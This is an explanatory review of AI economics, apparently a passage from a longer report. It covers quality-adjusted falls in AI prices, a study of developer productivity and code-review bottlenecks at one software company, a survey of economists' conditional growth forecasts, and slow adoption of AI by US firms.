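$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2\,t$$

Here the logit is the logarithm of the odds, and $\beta_2$ is the yearly change in price at a constant score. They used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since cost-conscious customers would ignore the rest. When they included all models, prices fell about half as fast. Their data also begin a year later than Epoch AI's and may miss an unusually steep early fall.

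How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. A single figure for "the price of AI" therefore leaves out most of the variation.

The best performance became more expensive even as older levels of performance became cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because models became larger and reasoned at greater length. When they held cost constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast, though the effect was much weaker on competition mathematics and programming. A benchmark trend that ignores price can therefore overstate how quickly AI is improving for customers with a fixed budget.

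Zhu's much lower figure comes from a hedonic index, which estimates how prices would have changed if quality had stayed the same. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average posted price rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms. But the models on sale also became more capable, and at the price difference between weaker and stronger models, that improvement was worth 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted price therefore fell by

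$$0.58 - 0.07 = 0.51$$

a year, or about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%). An index that followed the same models over time would show a fall of only 7%. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model by much, and usually release a better one at a similar price.

Averaging over all models explains only part of the gap between Zhu's result and the others, since even the lowest price among models capable enough to have ranked in the top quarter in January 2025 fell only about 2.3-fold a year. The period may also matter. Half of Zhu's decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

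The result also depends on the capability scale. Zhu tested three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates, each with and without six benchmarks flagged for possible contamination. The yearly fall ranged from 29% to 59%, partly because a hedonic index depends on the distances between models on the scale, and removing the flagged benchmarks changed those distances.

The November 2026 revision of Zhu's paper withdraws an earlier result for the price per completed task, because the data can't establish whether that price rose or fell. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens each model needs per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The index therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Emberson and Roodman's 13x.

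### How gains shrink between code and product

If AI makes programmers faster, companies should produce more software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before they merge it.

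The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers wrote an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. Merged pull requests per engineer rose by a factor of 2.31. The median size of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

But some of the increase would have happened without AI. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and estimated the general trend from colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If an adopter's output rises by 65% while the colleagues' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is 1.65/1.10, or 1.5x. The main estimate was 1.46x. Two stricter methods gave only about 1.14x and 1.18x, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods count the steep rise of early 2026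 as part of the general trend, so they probably understate an effect that grows with experience.

Developers chose when to start using AI, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The company was also an unusually favourable case, since it let its staff use commercial AI tools without spending limits. Even there, AI raised output by 44% in newer code but only about 12% in older code, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. All these figures are well below the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026, although that was their own estimate.

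Reviewers became a bottleneck. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by relying on automated review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Reverted changes did not become more common, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. If the company had kept its old standard of human review, it would probably have merged fewer changes.

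Gains can shrink further before they reach users. In a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A simple calculation shows how this can happen. A 180% rise means that coding goes 2.8 times as fast. If coding takes up 36% of the time needed for a release and everything else takes as long as before, releases become

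$$\frac{1}{0.64 + 0.36/2.8} \approx 1.3$$

times as frequent. The 36% is chosen to match the result, and developers may also have put more code into each release or written code that they never released. Downloads depend on yet another limit, since users don't have 30% more time to try new programs. They are an imperfect measure of value, though, because a program that one company writes for itself may be very useful and never appear in a download count.

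It is also hard to use output data to measure how much better each new model is. The company's developers gained access to several new Claude models during the study, and the researchers tried to estimate the effect of each release. They also tested an invented release date in August 2025, when no new model had come out. The invented release appeared to raise output as much as the real ones, because AI use was rising steadily. Forecasters therefore can't use these data to estimate how much a given gain on a capability index adds to output.

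In the same study, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. Revenue should therefore be read with caution as evidence of impact, because customers can greatly increase an AI company's revenue while they are still finding out what the extra spending is worth.

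### Forecasts of growth if AI advances quickly

Economists may disagree about AI's effect on growth because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy. They can also disagree about both and still give the same growth forecast. For example, one economist might give rapid AI progress a 60% chance and think it would add 1 percentage point to growth, while another gives it a 10% chance and thinks it would add 6 points. Both would expect AI to add 0.6 points.

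Conditional elicitation separates the two issues. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, described three levels that AI might reach by 2030 and asked for the probability of each. They then asked what growth would be if that level came about:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
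- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotic taxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days.

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and the final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Their median forecasts for annual US growth in the five years to 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% respectively. Weighting these by the probabilities gives

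$$0.386 \times 2.0 + 0.474 \times 2.6 + 0.140 \times 3.3 \approx 2.5$$

per cent, the same as the median economist's overall forecast. Individual answers could still be inconsistent, but as a group the economists' answers fit together well. The other groups' medians for 2030 were similar, and differences were larger for 2050:

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
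|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

US growth has reached 3.5% in recent history without AI that outperforms people at most tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives the economists' main reasons for expecting so little change. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants, chips and data centres take years to build. They also expected an ageing population and trade conflicts to offset some of the gains.

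Some individual forecasts were far from the medians. One superforecaster, who writes as Bayesian Investor, gave rapid progress a 49% chance and forecast growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. At that rate the economy would become more than 250 times as large in twenty years, compared with about 1.64 times as large at 2.5% a year.

Karger and colleagues also measured where the variation in economists' forecasts for 2030 came from. About 84% reflected each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16.1% came from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which level AI would reach. The researchers conclude that economists disagree mainly about AI's effects.

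That conclusion needs some caution. The median economist expects even rapid progress to raise growth only modestly, so the probability of rapid progress has little effect on the forecast. If the average economist raised that probability from 14% to 50%, expected growth would rise by only about a third of a percentage point. Each scenario also covers a wide range of AI capabilities. One respondent might picture an AI that barely qualifies as "rapid" and another a far more powerful one, and the calculation would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this problem is small, because most of the written explanations showed that respondents interpreted the scenarios in similar ways.

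The sample is another limitation. The researchers invited 4,866 economists and AI specialists, and only 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours. They corrected the economists' answers for experience and location, but could not correct for a greater interest in AI among participants. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to those rates.

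### What slow adoption shows about capability

The share of US firms that use AI is still low. It rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate of 6 percentage points a year, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms.

These figures limit how large an effect AI can have had on the whole economy so far, but they are much weaker evidence about what the models can do. As Sarma and colleagues point out, someone can expect very capable AI soon and still expect it to spread slowly, because regulation, public opposition or the cost of reorganising may hold firms back. At the software company, doubling output took ten months even with a public target and unlimited access to the tools. A firm without those advantages could take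 much longer with the same models.

The share of firms using AI is also a poor measure of how much each one uses it. A shop whose owner asks a chatbot for help with a letter counts as much as a bank that uses AI in every department. If the 22% of firms that already use AI doubled their use, the share would stay the same while the revenue of AI companies rose. Revenue can therefore grow quickly even when the number of firms using AI grows slowly.

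Low adoption does count against the claim that today's AI can replace ordinary employees with little effort from the employer. Firms would have a strong reason to buy such a system quickly, and competitors would pressure those that waited. But this argument is weaker for a model that came out last month, because firms have had little time to try it.

Forecasts of adoption may also prove too low. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected generative AI to assist with 10.1% of US working hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024. A similar measure in Todd's review of forecasts had already reached 5.7% by the end of 2025. If the two measures are comparable, a straight line through the 2024 and 2025 figures reaches 10.1% around the end of 2027.
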